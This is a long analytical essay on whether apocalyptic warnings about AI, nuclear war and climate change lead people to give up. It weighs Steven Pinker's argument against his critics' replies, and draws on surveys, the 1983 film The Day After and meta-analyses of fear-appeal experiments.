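Russell himself thinks that some dramatic presentations do harm. He told Pinker that whenever newspapers write about autonomous weapons, they illustrate the article with a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot from the films. He has told journalists that he won't talk to them if they do this. The picture leads readers to decide that the subject is science fiction and stop worrying about weapons that companies are already selling. Pinker expects apocalyptic images to make people despair, but in Russell's experience they make people dismiss the danger. Neither response leads to action, but people who despair need to hear that a solution exists, while people who dismiss the danger first need to hear that it is real.

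### How far the two sides agree

Freitas-Groff, a writer in the effective altruism movement and a great admirer of Pinker's earlier work, wrote the friendliest reply, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* It examines the three charges in Pinker's newspaper essay and finds that the two sides disagree less than either supposed. Both believe that humanity has made tremendous progress, will probably make more, and should deal with whatever threatens that progress. Torres similarly says that the prevailing view among people who study existential risk is already the one Pinker recommends, that the dangers are problems to be solved.

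Freitas-Groff points out that Pinker blames fear for the arms race of the 1960s but doesn't conclude that people should stop talking about nuclear weapons. Frightening people about one hostile country may start an arms race, but talking about gradual disarmament should not. If the answer for nuclear weapons is to talk about them in a better way, the same could be true for AI. Freitas-Groff also says that Pinker's argument about diversion begs the question by assuming that the risk from AI is not serious.

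He partly accepts the charge about psychological effects. He has seen some effective altruists neglect near-term goods, such as good manners and avoiding harm to animals, supposedly to be more productive in the long run. But these people work too single-mindedly for the distant future, whereas Pinker was worried about people who stop working for it altogether.

Freitas-Groff also reports that AI safety researchers objected strongly when he suggested in the summer of 2017 that they do more to spread awareness of the risk. They thought exaggeration could do great harm, and they especially wanted to avoid doom-mongering. If their reaction was typical, Pinker was accusing some of the people most careful to avoid the kind of talk he disliked. This picture of cautious researchers fits 2018 better than 2026, when Scott Alexander was challenging Pinker to debate extinction in public.

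Freitas-Groff is less convincing when he says that researchers had mostly stopped using enormous stakes to justify attention to vanishingly small risks. Pinker mocked that argument in his conversation with Russell by asking whether we should also prepare for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils, since their probability isn't zero either. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether they should. His own case rests on what companies are building, so Pinker's objection doesn't apply to it. But some of Pinker's critics did use the argument he was attacking. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* appeals to the astronomical number of people who could live in the future, and says that even a small reduction in the risk of losing them is worthwhile. Torres makes a similar appeal.

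A much less friendly reply appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2018, two days after the magazine ran a piece on Pinker. In a comment, Chivian (2018), who co-founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, wrote that people who do not recognise and understand a danger will never find "the means or the will" to prevent it. Chivian spends most of the comment attacking Pinker's expertise, and imagines him telling everyone that things will be all right, which Pinker denies believing. Chivian's examples are nuclear war and climate change, both of which Pinker recognises as dangers.

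The objection is stronger for the dangers that Pinker calls imaginary. If he is wrong about one of them and people follow his advice, nobody will be working on it. But recognising a danger, though necessary for preventing it, isn't always enough. A warning might help the people Chivian worries about, who don't know of the danger, but harm those Pinker worries about, who know of it and have given up.

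The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with Pinker more than any of these critics do, and he thinks several other threats are more urgent than AI. In his 2018 *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, he accepts Pinker's facts and most of his policies but says the same facts terrify him. He doesn't doubt that conditional optimism is useful, but he is troubled by the gap between how useful a belief is and how likely it is to be true. A placebo may work for people who believe in it, but people can't make themselves believe in something they know is a placebo.

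Aaronson then imagines a prison from which the inmates could escape if they were all optimistic enough to try together. One inmate sees that the others have no hope, and reasonably concludes that he will die there. He accepts that escape is possible but doubts that the others will join him, so he lacks the kind of efficacy that matters most for global dangers. Pinker's remedy of telling people that problems are solvable won't help this inmate, who needs evidence that other people will act. Pinker does have some, such as the cuts in nuclear arsenals, but Aaronson doubts that this progress will continue. On climate change, he thinks the time to start acting was more than forty years ago, and that political resistance has grown as the evidence has become clearer.

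Aaronson says he is depressed by how little people have done about dangers they already know of, and even by the hostile reviews of Pinker's book. This is also awkward for Pinker, because Aaronson's gloom doesn't come from hearing that the world is about to end.

### Anecdotes on both sides

Pinker cited Easterbrook's claim that "collapse anxiety" makes Americans unhappy, but Torres could find no data to support it. Torres then suggested that worrying about the end of the world might lead people to fly less, donate money or study a useful subject. The evidence for this was equally thin, consisting of two examples. Fear about the future had been Torres's own strongest motive for a career in the field, and David Denkenberger works on feeding people after a global catastrophe. Both responded to the danger by working on it, and anyone who responded by giving up would not be in the field as an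 example.

Pinker's evidence in 2019 has the same weakness. He had received about 1,500 letters about the book, mostly positive. His favourite came from a teacher who had found it harrowing to discuss the news with classes every week and had suffered bouts of depression. After reading the book, the teacher slept better and could put the frightening headlines in context. Pinker took the letter as confirmation that learning about progress leads to "not complacency but engagement". The teacher writes about harnessing young people's energy to solve problems, but most of the letter describes feeling better, and someone can feel better about nuclear weapons without working to reduce the danger.

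The two sides interpreted evidence about children's fears differently. Pinker reported that a quarter of Australian children believed the world would end before they got older. Torres traced the figure to a report that also found 44 per cent of children worried about the future impact of climate change, and called this encouraging because it meant that young people were taking the danger seriously. The two figures measure different things, since believing that the world will end is closer to fatalism than worrying about the climate is, and neither measures what the children went on to do.

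*Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* points out that Pinker lists the harms that warnings may do but gives no way to weigh them against the catastrophes that warnings might prevent, and no threshold above which a danger would be worth discussing. To compare the two, he would need to know how many people give up after hearing a warning and how many start working to prevent the danger. His critics needed the same figures to show that he was wrong, and they didn't have them either.

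## Do people who expect catastrophe give up? Surveys and the nuclear example

Pinker cited one survey as evidence that people who expect the worst give up. For *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015), Randle and Eckersley questioned 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013. Pinker reported one of the survey's results correctly, but its other results make his case look much weaker.

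### What the survey found

Randle and Eckersley used an online panel company, which filled quotas for age, sex and region in each country. Respondents rated how likely it was that "our existing way of life" would end within a hundred years, and how likely it was that humans would die out in that time. They also said whether they agreed with six statements about the future. Fifty-four per cent put the chance of our way of life ending at 50 per cent or more, and 24 per cent said the same of human extinction.

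The table shows what percentage of each group agreed with four of the statements, which appear here in shortened form.

| Statement | End of our way of life: chance under 50% (958 people) | End of our way of life: 50% or more (1,112) | Human extinction: chance under 50% (1,571) | Human extinction: 50% or more (502) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must focus on ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
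| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We must transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement for a better world | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

Pessimists were more likely to favour withdrawal, saying that people should look after their own. The difference was 10 percentage points for those who expected the end of our way of life and 16 for those who expected extinction, too much to put down to chance. But pessimists were about as likely as everyone else to say they wanted a transformation.

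Pinker reported only that 52 per cent of the pessimists agreed with looking after ourselves. He didn't mention that 42 per cent of the other respondents agreed too, or that 79 per cent of the pessimists wanted to transform the way we live. Respondents could agree with both statements, and at least 31 per cent of the pessimists must have done so, since 52 and 79 add up to 131.

That is consistent, because a parent can put her children first and still want her country to burn less coal. The statement about looking after ourselves is only a rough measure of withdrawal, because it opens by saying that the future looks grim, which a pessimist will accept before reading the rest. It is a poor measure of fatalism, because it doesn't say that nothing can be done.

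Pinker described the fatalist's attitude as "Eat, drink, and be merry, for tomorrow we die!" Of the two statements about withdrawal, the one about enjoying life now is closer to this. People who expected our way of life to end were slightly less likely than others to agree with it, but people who expected extinction were 6 points more likely to. Agreement with the statement is also an imperfect measure of fatalism. Randle and Eckersley found that people who agreed with one of the two statements were not especially likely to agree with the other, and they suspected that the one about enjoying life also captured other attitudes. A cheerful person with no fear of the future could easily agree with it.

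Pessimists were also about 4 points less likely to place their hope in a global movement. The difference is small, and for extinction it could be chance, but it suggests slightly less faith in acting with others. The difference was much larger on a statement Pinker didn't discuss, that we face a final conflict between good and evil. Among those who gave extinction at least an even chance, 58 per cent agreed, compared with 29 per cent of those who thought it unlikely. People who believe they are in such a conflict may well want to fight in it, so this result fits Pinker's later worry about radicalism better than his worry about fatalism.

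### What the survey cannot show

Pinker's claim is about the effects of warnings, but Randle and Eckersley didn't ask which warnings their respondents had heard. A sermon, a war on the news or a factory closure might lead someone to expect civilisation to collapse. Withdrawing from public life could also make people more likely to believe that the world is finished, rather than the other way round. Respondents who had felt more stressed in the past month tended to rate extinction as more likely, but the correlation was weak (0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match), and stress could be either a cause or an effect of the belief.

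Pessimists also tended to be more concerned about global problems such as water shortages, epidemics and poverty. This correlation was a little stronger, at 0.26 for extinction. It counts somewhat against the idea that pessimists had stopped caring, though people can care about a problem and still think it hopeless.

Agreeing with a statement is also much easier than acting on it. Only 13 of the 2,073 people disagreed with all six statements, and nobody had to show that they had changed anything about their lives. Both the high support for transformation and the agreement about looking after ourselves are therefore weak evidence of whether pessimists were doing anything useful or had stopped.

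In *Many fear the worst for humanity*, an article for a general audience, Randle and Eckersley treated the answers as signs of a general unease, not as considered estimates of risk. They thought this unease could lead to a much greater effort against global threats or weaken people's faith in society and government. We can't tell from their survey which is happening.

### Polls on the end of the world

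Pinker also gave figures for how many people expect the world to end. Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* shows that the figure for Australian children reached Pinker third-hand, through a website and a paper that cited the original report. Pinker was quoting Elin Kelsey, an environmental communicator, who said the children expected the end because they were so troubled about the state of the world, but the percentage alone can't show why they expected it.

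His figure of 15 per cent of people worldwide matches a poll of 16,262 adults in 21 countries, Ipsos' *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World is Coming* (2012). The poll found 14 per cent, which IBTimes UK's *Apocalypse 2012* (2012) reported as 15, and only 4 per cent agreed strongly. Ipsos asked the question in March 2012 along with others about the Mayan calendar, which some people thought predicted the end of the world that December. Ipsos didn't ask what would end the world, and Keren Gottfried, who managed the research, said that people might have in mind the hand of God, a natural disaster or a political event. Many of the 14 per cent may therefore never have heard a scientist's warning.

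It is also unclear how seriously they meant it. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog post *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024) points out that few people seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to have to repay them. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and 8 per cent did tell Ipsos they had felt anxiety or fear about 2012. But if most believers went on paying their mortgages, their belief was probably too shallow to make them give up on arms control or the climate either.

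A newer study, *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026), asked in more detail what people believe about the end of the world. It surveyed 1,409 American adults from several religious groups and none. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime, consistent with Pinker's figure of between a quarter and a third of Americans. Each participant read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI, and said how serious it was and how far they would go to deal with it.

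People who thought the end was near wanted to do more, not less, as we would expect if the belief made people give up. Belief that God or another supernatural force would bring about the end did reduce support for action. But people who felt they had some personal control over the outcome were more willing to accept drastic measures, according to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now*, an account from the lead author's university. It therefore matters a great deal whether people who think the end is near also think that people can influence it.

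Despite these results, apocalyptic beliefs could still be harmful. The extreme actions in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026) included martial law and spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem. A public that is ready for martial law isn't passive, but it could easily support the disastrous overreactions that Pinker also warned about. The study controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking, but it observed people's beliefs without changing them, so it can't show that the beliefs caused the support.

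Billet thinks that some apocalyptic talk discourages people. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, he says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That would support Pinker, but it is hard to reconcile with Billet's own finding that people who expect the end soon are more willing to act.

### Nuclear fear in the 1980s

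Surveys of vague expectations are limited evidence. In the early 1980s millions of people feared a specific catastrophe, nuclear war, and psychologists could study what they did about it. The historian Luc-André Brunet describes in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* (2023) how relations between the superpowers worsened in the late 1970s, up to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and people came to fear that a nuclear war might start, perhaps even by accident. A mass movement against nuclear weapons grew in response. In the United States its main demand was a mutual freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals.

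Most of the relevant research dates from that decade. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 suitable articles published since the end of the Cold War, but most didn't build on one another. They count a 1992 article by Schatz and Fiske among the last major reviews.

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies. She compared the average American to a friend of hers who had cancer and about a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend was afraid when asked about it, but she rarely thought about it and lived as before. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three on average. By then some 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40 per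 cent in the 1950s. Yet most Americans did nothing to prevent one, such as writing to their representatives, giving money to campaigns or even signing petitions.

This inaction resembles the fatalism Pinker describes, but it doesn't prove that warnings had made people despair. Seventy-seven per cent of Americans supported a mutual freeze, so most of them could name a remedy they favoured. They had much less confidence that anything they did would bring it about. Fiske calls this a low sense of political efficacy, and she doesn't think it was irrational, because one citizen's letter may make no difference to nuclear policy. She also points out that most people do very little about any political issue beyond voting, so their inaction on nuclear weapons needs no special explanation.

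The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied the survivors of Hiroshima, argued that people protect themselves from an unbearable threat by ceasing to feel it. He called this "psychic numbing". It differs from fatalism, because someone who is numb needn't have any opinion about whether war can be prevented, but it could lead to the same inaction.

Fiske doubted this. Some therapists had found intense nuclear fear in their patients, but people who choose a therapist known as a peace activist are not typical. She also warned that researchers who worry about nuclear war tend to assume that everyone else does too, and then have to explain why the worry doesn't show. She thought most people weren't thinking about it. If Lifton was right, a more frightening warning might make people even more numb, but if Fiske was right, it might at least remind them of a danger they already wanted to reduce.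 The surveys couldn't show who was right, because people would report little worry under either theory.

Some evidence suggests that nuclear fear made people live for the present. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Private saving was lower where more people thought a world war was likely, even after allowing for other influences on saving. A 10 per cent increase in the share of people expecting war went with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the saving rate. This is Pinker's best evidence from the period, because it concerns what people did with their money and not what they told a pollster. However, the twenty countries differ in many ways that are hard to allow for, and an effect that large is a little suspicious. People who stop saving for retirement may also still try to prevent a war, for example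 by marching against missiles.

### Who became active

Fiske compared the small minority of Americans who campaigned against nuclear weapons with everyone else. The campaigners thought about nuclear war often, perhaps for several minutes a day, and could picture it in detail, with burning buildings and people screaming. In some studies they reported more worry and anger than other people, but less hopelessness. They believed that nobody could expect to survive a nuclear war, but that citizens working together could help prevent one.

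The survivalists, by contrast, who built shelters and stored food, thought that a nuclear war was likely and that nobody could prevent it, but that they could live through it. They reported little worry, and they acted on these beliefs by preparing for the war instead of trying to stop it.

Fiske also describes an early survey that sorted people by their attitude to the threat. One group, whom the researchers called hedonists, thought the prospect of war justified enjoying themselves now. These are the people Pinker has in mind. They considered war quite likely but were only moderately worried about it. Another group, the "altruistic fatalists", believed that war could not be prevented and that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. The most anxious people were those who favoured disarmament. In this survey at least, people who wanted to change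 things were more afraid than those who had accepted the outcome.

The comparison can't quite show that efficacy turns fear into action. Activists also tended to take part in other kinds of politics and to have friends and family who supported what they did. Their confidence may have been partly a result of years of campaigning. Their fear could be a result too, since people who read a lot about warheads will probably become more worried about them.

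### A film about the end

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and the misery that follows. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Few apocalyptic warnings have reached so many people at once, and researchers carried out dozens of studies of its effects.

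Many people expected the television film *The Day After* to turn viewers against the arms race. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. They found no great shift in views about weapons or war. Messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups also showed no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, though presidents often gain support when the country seems to be in danger.

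Fiske found much the same across the studies she reviewed. People thought more about nuclear war and felt more hopeless about it, but their policy preferences did not change. Some contacted anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information, and the extra attention faded within weeks. The film depicted the threat vividly but, she notes, did not deal with policy or with what political action could achieve.

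The result closest to what Pinker predicts comes from a household survey. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. People's feelings about nuclear war had become more passive. They were less hopeful of surviving it, had less desire to survive it, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

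Pinker can point out that an apocalyptic film lowered viewers' sense of efficacy, and his critics can reply that it still made them want to do something. No wave of protest followed, which suggests that many viewers didn't act on that wish. People who hadn't seen the film changed in many of the same ways, so the publicity around it probably had an effect of its own.

*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation from the University of Connecticut, reports no drop in efficacy, or any other effect, from seeing the film. It also reports that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, so a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers could wrongly suggest that the film increased their sense of control. In an experiment for the same dissertation, a frightening message made women more active and men less active, which suggests that an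 overall average can hide opposite reactions.

President Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film helped to change his policy and made the world safer for a time. It is hard to know how much the film influenced him, since he also had advisers, allies and the Soviet government to deal with. But unlike most other viewers, who doubted that they could do anything, Reagan could act on his gloom by negotiating with Moscow.

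## What experiments show about fear, hope and action

*The Day After* frightened people without offering a remedy, but they chose whether to watch it, so viewers may already have differed from non-viewers. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive a frightening message or a milder one, then comparing what the two groups believe, intend and do. Psychologists have tested fear appeals this way since the early 1950s, mostly on topics such as smoking, vaccination and cancer.

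### How fear might lead to action or denial

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against messages that make them anxious. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, some stop paying attention, and some turn on the speaker and reject the arguments. Others avoid the subject afterwards by forgetting the message, losing interest or playing down the danger.

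To explain why some people defend themselves while others act, researchers often use the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies it to people who text at the wheel. Imagine that one of them sees a film about a woman who killed a cyclist while reading a message:

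1. The driver judges the threat. He considers how bad a crash would be and how likely he is to have one. If a crash seems minor or unlikely, he ignores the film.
2. If the threat frightens him, he judges the remedy. He considers whether putting his phone away would prevent a crash (response efficacy) and whether he could bring himself to do it (self-efficacy).
3. If he thinks the remedy would work and that he can manage it, he deals with the danger by locking his phone in the boot. Psychologists call this danger control.
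4. If he doubts either, he is still afraid, so he deals with the fear instead. He tells himself that he is a good enough driver to text safely, and he carries on texting. Psychologists call this fear control.

Fear control takes other forms too. Someone frightened by a message about a virus may avoid further information or reject the message, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* points out.

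The driver who keeps texting has failed to act, as Pinker would predict, but he isn't a fatalist, because he has persuaded himself that there won't be a crash. In the model, fear also need not weaken people's belief in a remedy. The driver may already have doubted, before he saw the film, that he could ignore his phone, because his boss expects instant replies. Pinker's argument also requires that hearing about a danger makes people think nothing will prevent it.

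### Results from health experiments

Most of these experiments are small, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. They usually express the result as an effect size called *d*, which is the average score of people who received the frightening message minus the average score of those who didn't, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A *d* of zero means the message made no difference, and a negative *d* means it backfired. A *d* of 0.3 means the average person who received the message scored better than about 62 per cent of those who didn't.

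In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Messages that combined strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour the most. Strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses, as they expected from the model. Telling people that the remedy worked had an effect of about 0.26 on behaviour, and telling them that they could carry it out had one of about 0.25.

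*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) later combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in all. The results supported the hypothesis that a frightening message works less well when it says nothing about efficacy, rather than the stronger hypothesis that such a message backfires, leaving people less willing to protect themselves than if they had never received it. The average effect was 0.21 without an efficacy statement and 0.43 with one.

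Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated messages that didn't mention the remedy from messages that cast doubt on it. They used 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, and counted people's intentions and actions but not their attitudes. The table shows their averages beside the earlier ones, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Kind of frightening message | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
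|---|---|---|
| All messages | 0.29 (248) | 0.31 (158) |
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 (92) | 0.35 (81), remedy works |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 (154) | 0.18 (60), silent on whether the remedy works |
| Casts doubt on the remedy | not separated | 0.23 (17) |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 (13) | 0.06 (11) |

The messages that cast doubt on the remedy are the closest in this research to telling people that they are doomed. One warned readers that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. Such messages still moved people slightly towards the recommended behaviour, and did no worse than messages that didn't say whether the remedy worked. This is evidence against the idea that a frightening message without a good remedy makes people give up. However, a warning that condoms sometimes fail is only a mild version of the message that worries Pinker, which would be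 more like telling people that they will catch HIV whatever they do.

Bigsby and Albarracín also found that assuring people they could carry out the remedy (self-efficacy) added nothing, whereas telling them it worked (response efficacy) did help. This is surprising, since in Witte's model people need to believe both. The result may not be reliable, because only one of the experiments that measured intentions or behaviour varied the two separately. Still, it suggests that encouraging people cannot replace convincing them that the remedy works.

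Dolores Albarracín worked on both of the two most recent meta-analyses, and they include many of the same experiments, so they are not independent checks on each other. A stricter analysis from 2013, by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, gave a less favourable result. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, it found an average effect on behaviour of 0.11 across eight comparisons, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people who received a strong fear appeal, those with high efficacy did better than those with low efficacy by 0.31, across six comparisons. Peters and his colleagues concluded that threats change behaviour only when efficacy is high.

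This disagreement affects what health organisations do. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American group that campaigns against drug abuse, thinks they don't work. Researchers on both sides agree that frightening messages do little for people who lack efficacy unless something also raises it. They disagree about whether the effect on these people is small, absent or harmful.

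### Did any of the messages backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average. But the results of individual samples varied far more than chance would explain, from −1.57 to 3.01. The lowest came from a 1966 experiment in which smokers who received the more frightening message were much less likely to get checked for disease. They may have feared what the check would find.

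Another experiment in the analysis shows how much the remedy can matter. People received a frightening message about bulimia that urged them to talk to someone who could help. The effect was 1.40 when the message said that this would be easy, and −0.60 when it said that this would probably be difficult. These effects are very large and in opposite directions, as Witte's model predicts, but each figure comes from only 22 people.

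A vaccination study had a similarly surprising result. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to make the risks of disease vivid. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that the pictures increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. The viewers became more worried about vaccines, which is different from deciding that no remedy could work.

Very frightening messages don't seem to work better than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with 21 samples from experiments that had at least three levels of fear. The difference in effect between high and moderate fear was −0.05, effectively zero, though with so few samples they could have missed a modest difference in either direction. If the same is true of global dangers, describing a serious danger as the end of the world may gain nothing, even if it does no harm.

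Most of the evidence is also about what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared two tetanus flipcharts, with and without a fear appeal, and uptake was the same.

### From personal health to the climate

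Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed 248 samples, 202 of which concerned health. Health messages usually recommend something readers can do alone and benefit from themselves, such as getting an injection. But someone who gives up flying to limit global warming will hardly affect the temperature, and it would be misleading to tell her otherwise. Like the inmate in Aaronson's imaginary prison, she needs reason to think that others will act too.

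The meta-analyses differ on whether fear works for such problems. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for the environment and society, close to their overall average, while Bigsby and Albarracín found 0.06, which is close to nothing. Each figure rests on about a dozen samples, so neither is conclusive. One old experiment in the earlier analysis, by Powell in 1965, compared threats to the listener, to his family and to the nation. The threat to the family had a large effect (0.84), the threat to the nation had almost none (0.01), and the threat to the listener backfired (−0.52). Each of these figures comes from fewer than 30 people, so the experiment is only weak evidence that people respond differently to collective dangers.

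Studies of climate messages deal with dangers closer to those Pinker writes about. In *"Fear Won't Do It"*, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole (2009) asked people in Britain how they reacted to different images of climate change. Dramatic and frightening images caught people's attention and made the issue seem important, but also tended to make them feel they could do nothing about it. Images of everyday actions, such as saving energy, made them feel more able to help.

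Pinker's argument depends on this further step, from hearing about a danger to doubting that one can do anything about it. The research relied on small groups and what people said about pictures, so it can't show that anyone went on to do less. Feeling personally helpless also differs from thinking the world is finished, since someone who feels unable to stop a flood alone may still vote for a government that will build a barrier.

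Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, found another way a dire message could backfire. They gave 97 American students a news article about global warming. Both versions began with the same facts, but one ended with the devastation to come and the other with possible solutions. Feinberg and Willer had already asked the students how strongly they believed that the world is just and people get what they deserve. Among strong believers in a just world, the dire ending increased doubt that global warming was real, while the hopeful ending reduced it. In a second study, with 45 people, some did a word exercise to bring the idea of a just world to mind before they watched a frightening video. This group became more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

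Feinberg and Willer argue that people reject the catastrophe to protect their belief that the world is fair, which the deaths of innocent children would contradict. Apocalyptic framing did harm here, as Pinker warned, but the harm was denial rather than fatalism. The samples were also very small for an effect that depends on the kind of reader.

The largest experiment on climate messages was much bigger. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven brief interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of them presented facts about the effects of climate change in the gloomy style that news media often use. The researchers measured four results, and a different intervention did best on each of the three that could be improved:

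- Belief in climate change rose most, by 2.3 per cent, when people thought about how it would affect them and the places they lived in.
- Support for climate policies rose most, by 2.6 per cent, when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation.
- Willingness to share climate information on social media rose most, by 12.1 per cent, after the gloomy message.
- None of the interventions increased costly effort. To measure it, the researchers had people work through tedious pages of numbers and paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed. Several interventions reduced the number of trees, including the gloomy message.

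The gloomy message therefore made people more likely to pass on a warning but less willing to work. Pinker could fairly cite this result, since it measures effort rather than opinions. But gloom wasn't the only thing that reduced effort, and people who had just spent several minutes reading or writing may have had less patience for pages of numbers. The result also helps explain why gloomy messages spread, whatever their effect on readers, and why someone who judges a warning by how often people share it will conclude that it works.

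### Does hope work better?

If frightening messages can leave people feeling helpless, good news seems a natural alternative. Pinker offers it in graphs of falling poverty and shrinking nuclear arsenals. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) tested a similar approach to climate change in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*. Some people read an optimistic message about progress in reducing global carbon emissions, and others read a pessimistic one about the lack of it.

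In this experiment, the optimistic message made climate change seem less dangerous and less distressing, without making people feel more able to do something about it. It led to complacency and motivated people less than the pessimistic message, which did not lead to despair. This result counts against Pinker's expectation that people will keep working on a problem once they learn that past efforts succeeded.

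But the result depends on the kind of hope. Romer illustrates conditional optimism with two children. One hopes for presents and waits for them. The other wants a tree house and thinks she can build one if she finds some wood and nails and persuades other children to help. Both are hopeful, but only the second has a reason to act. A message that emissions have stopped rising may encourage people to wait, like the first child. A conditionally optimistic message would say that emissions stopped rising because of what governments and companies did, and that they will start rising again unless people press for more action.

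In *How hope and doubt affect climate change mobilization* (2019), Jennifer Marlon and colleagues used surveys of Americans to distinguish kinds of hope and doubt about climate change. People whose hope came from what humans could do were more likely to support climate policies and take political action, while those who hoped that God or nature would take care of the problem were less likely to do either. People who doubted that enough people were willing to act also tended to be more engaged, while those who thought the climate was beyond human control tended to be less engaged.

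These are correlations, so people may have become hopeful because they were already active. But the results separate pessimism from fatalism, as Pinker's argument requires, and only fatalism was correlated with inaction. They also agree with the recent study of Americans' beliefs about the end of the world, in which people who felt some control over the outcome were more willing to accept drastic measures.

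### Doomism as a reason for delay

Some people now say openly that it is too late to prevent a climate catastrophe, a view critics call doomism. It may be common among the young. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56 per cent agreed that humanity was doomed. But agreeing with a short statement in a survey doesn't show that someone has given up, since it could express anger at governments as easily as a belief that the outcome is settled.

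The climate scientist Michael Mann has made the best-known argument against doomism, in *The New Climate War* (2021). Mann has spent much of his career defending climate science against people who deny it, so nobody can accuse him of playing down the danger. His argument runs like this:

1. The evidence for warming has become too strong for the fossil-fuel industry and its allies to deny convincingly.
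2. They can protect their business just as well by delaying action as by denying the problem.
3. People who think that catastrophe is now unavoidable have no reason to demand cuts in emissions.
4. Doomism therefore leads to the same inaction as denial, and serves the same interests, even when the people who spread it are sincere.

Mann also thinks that doomism is bad science. Climate models suggest that temperatures would stop rising within a few years of net carbon dioxide emissions reaching zero. Each fraction of a degree of warming avoided reduces the damage, so there is no single date after which effort becomes pointless. He wants warnings to combine "urgency and agency", meaning that the danger is serious and that people can still limit it.

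Mann agrees with Pinker about fatalism but doesn't conclude that people should hear less about the danger. He objects to the false claim that no remedy is left. A fossil-fuel company might welcome that claim, but would hardly welcome a warning that its product will cause a disaster unless governments restrict it. Mann's third step still needs evidence. It follows logically from what doomists say, but people don't always act as their stated beliefs imply, and some who call themselves doomed still march and vote.

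### Which warnings Pinker's claim fits

Someone might warn that a dangerous virus could kill millions unless governments pay for a vaccine, that it could kill millions, or that it will kill millions and nothing can stop it. Pinker's charge applies to all three warnings if people hear them as predictions of doom, but the evidence differs for each.

Pinker's charge of fatalism does not fit warnings that offer a remedy well. In health experiments, frightening messages that include a remedy work better than any others, and Pinker's own recommendations on nuclear weapons and the climate take this form. The result is less certain for remedies that depend on governments, because few experiments have tested them.

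For the second warning, most of the health evidence supports Pinker's critics, since frightening messages that omit the remedy still have a small positive effect on average. The climate evidence is less favorable to them. People said that frightening images made them feel powerless, and in the 63-country experiment a gloomy message reduced effort. A writer who describes a global danger without offering a remedy may leave readers more concerned but no more able to act.

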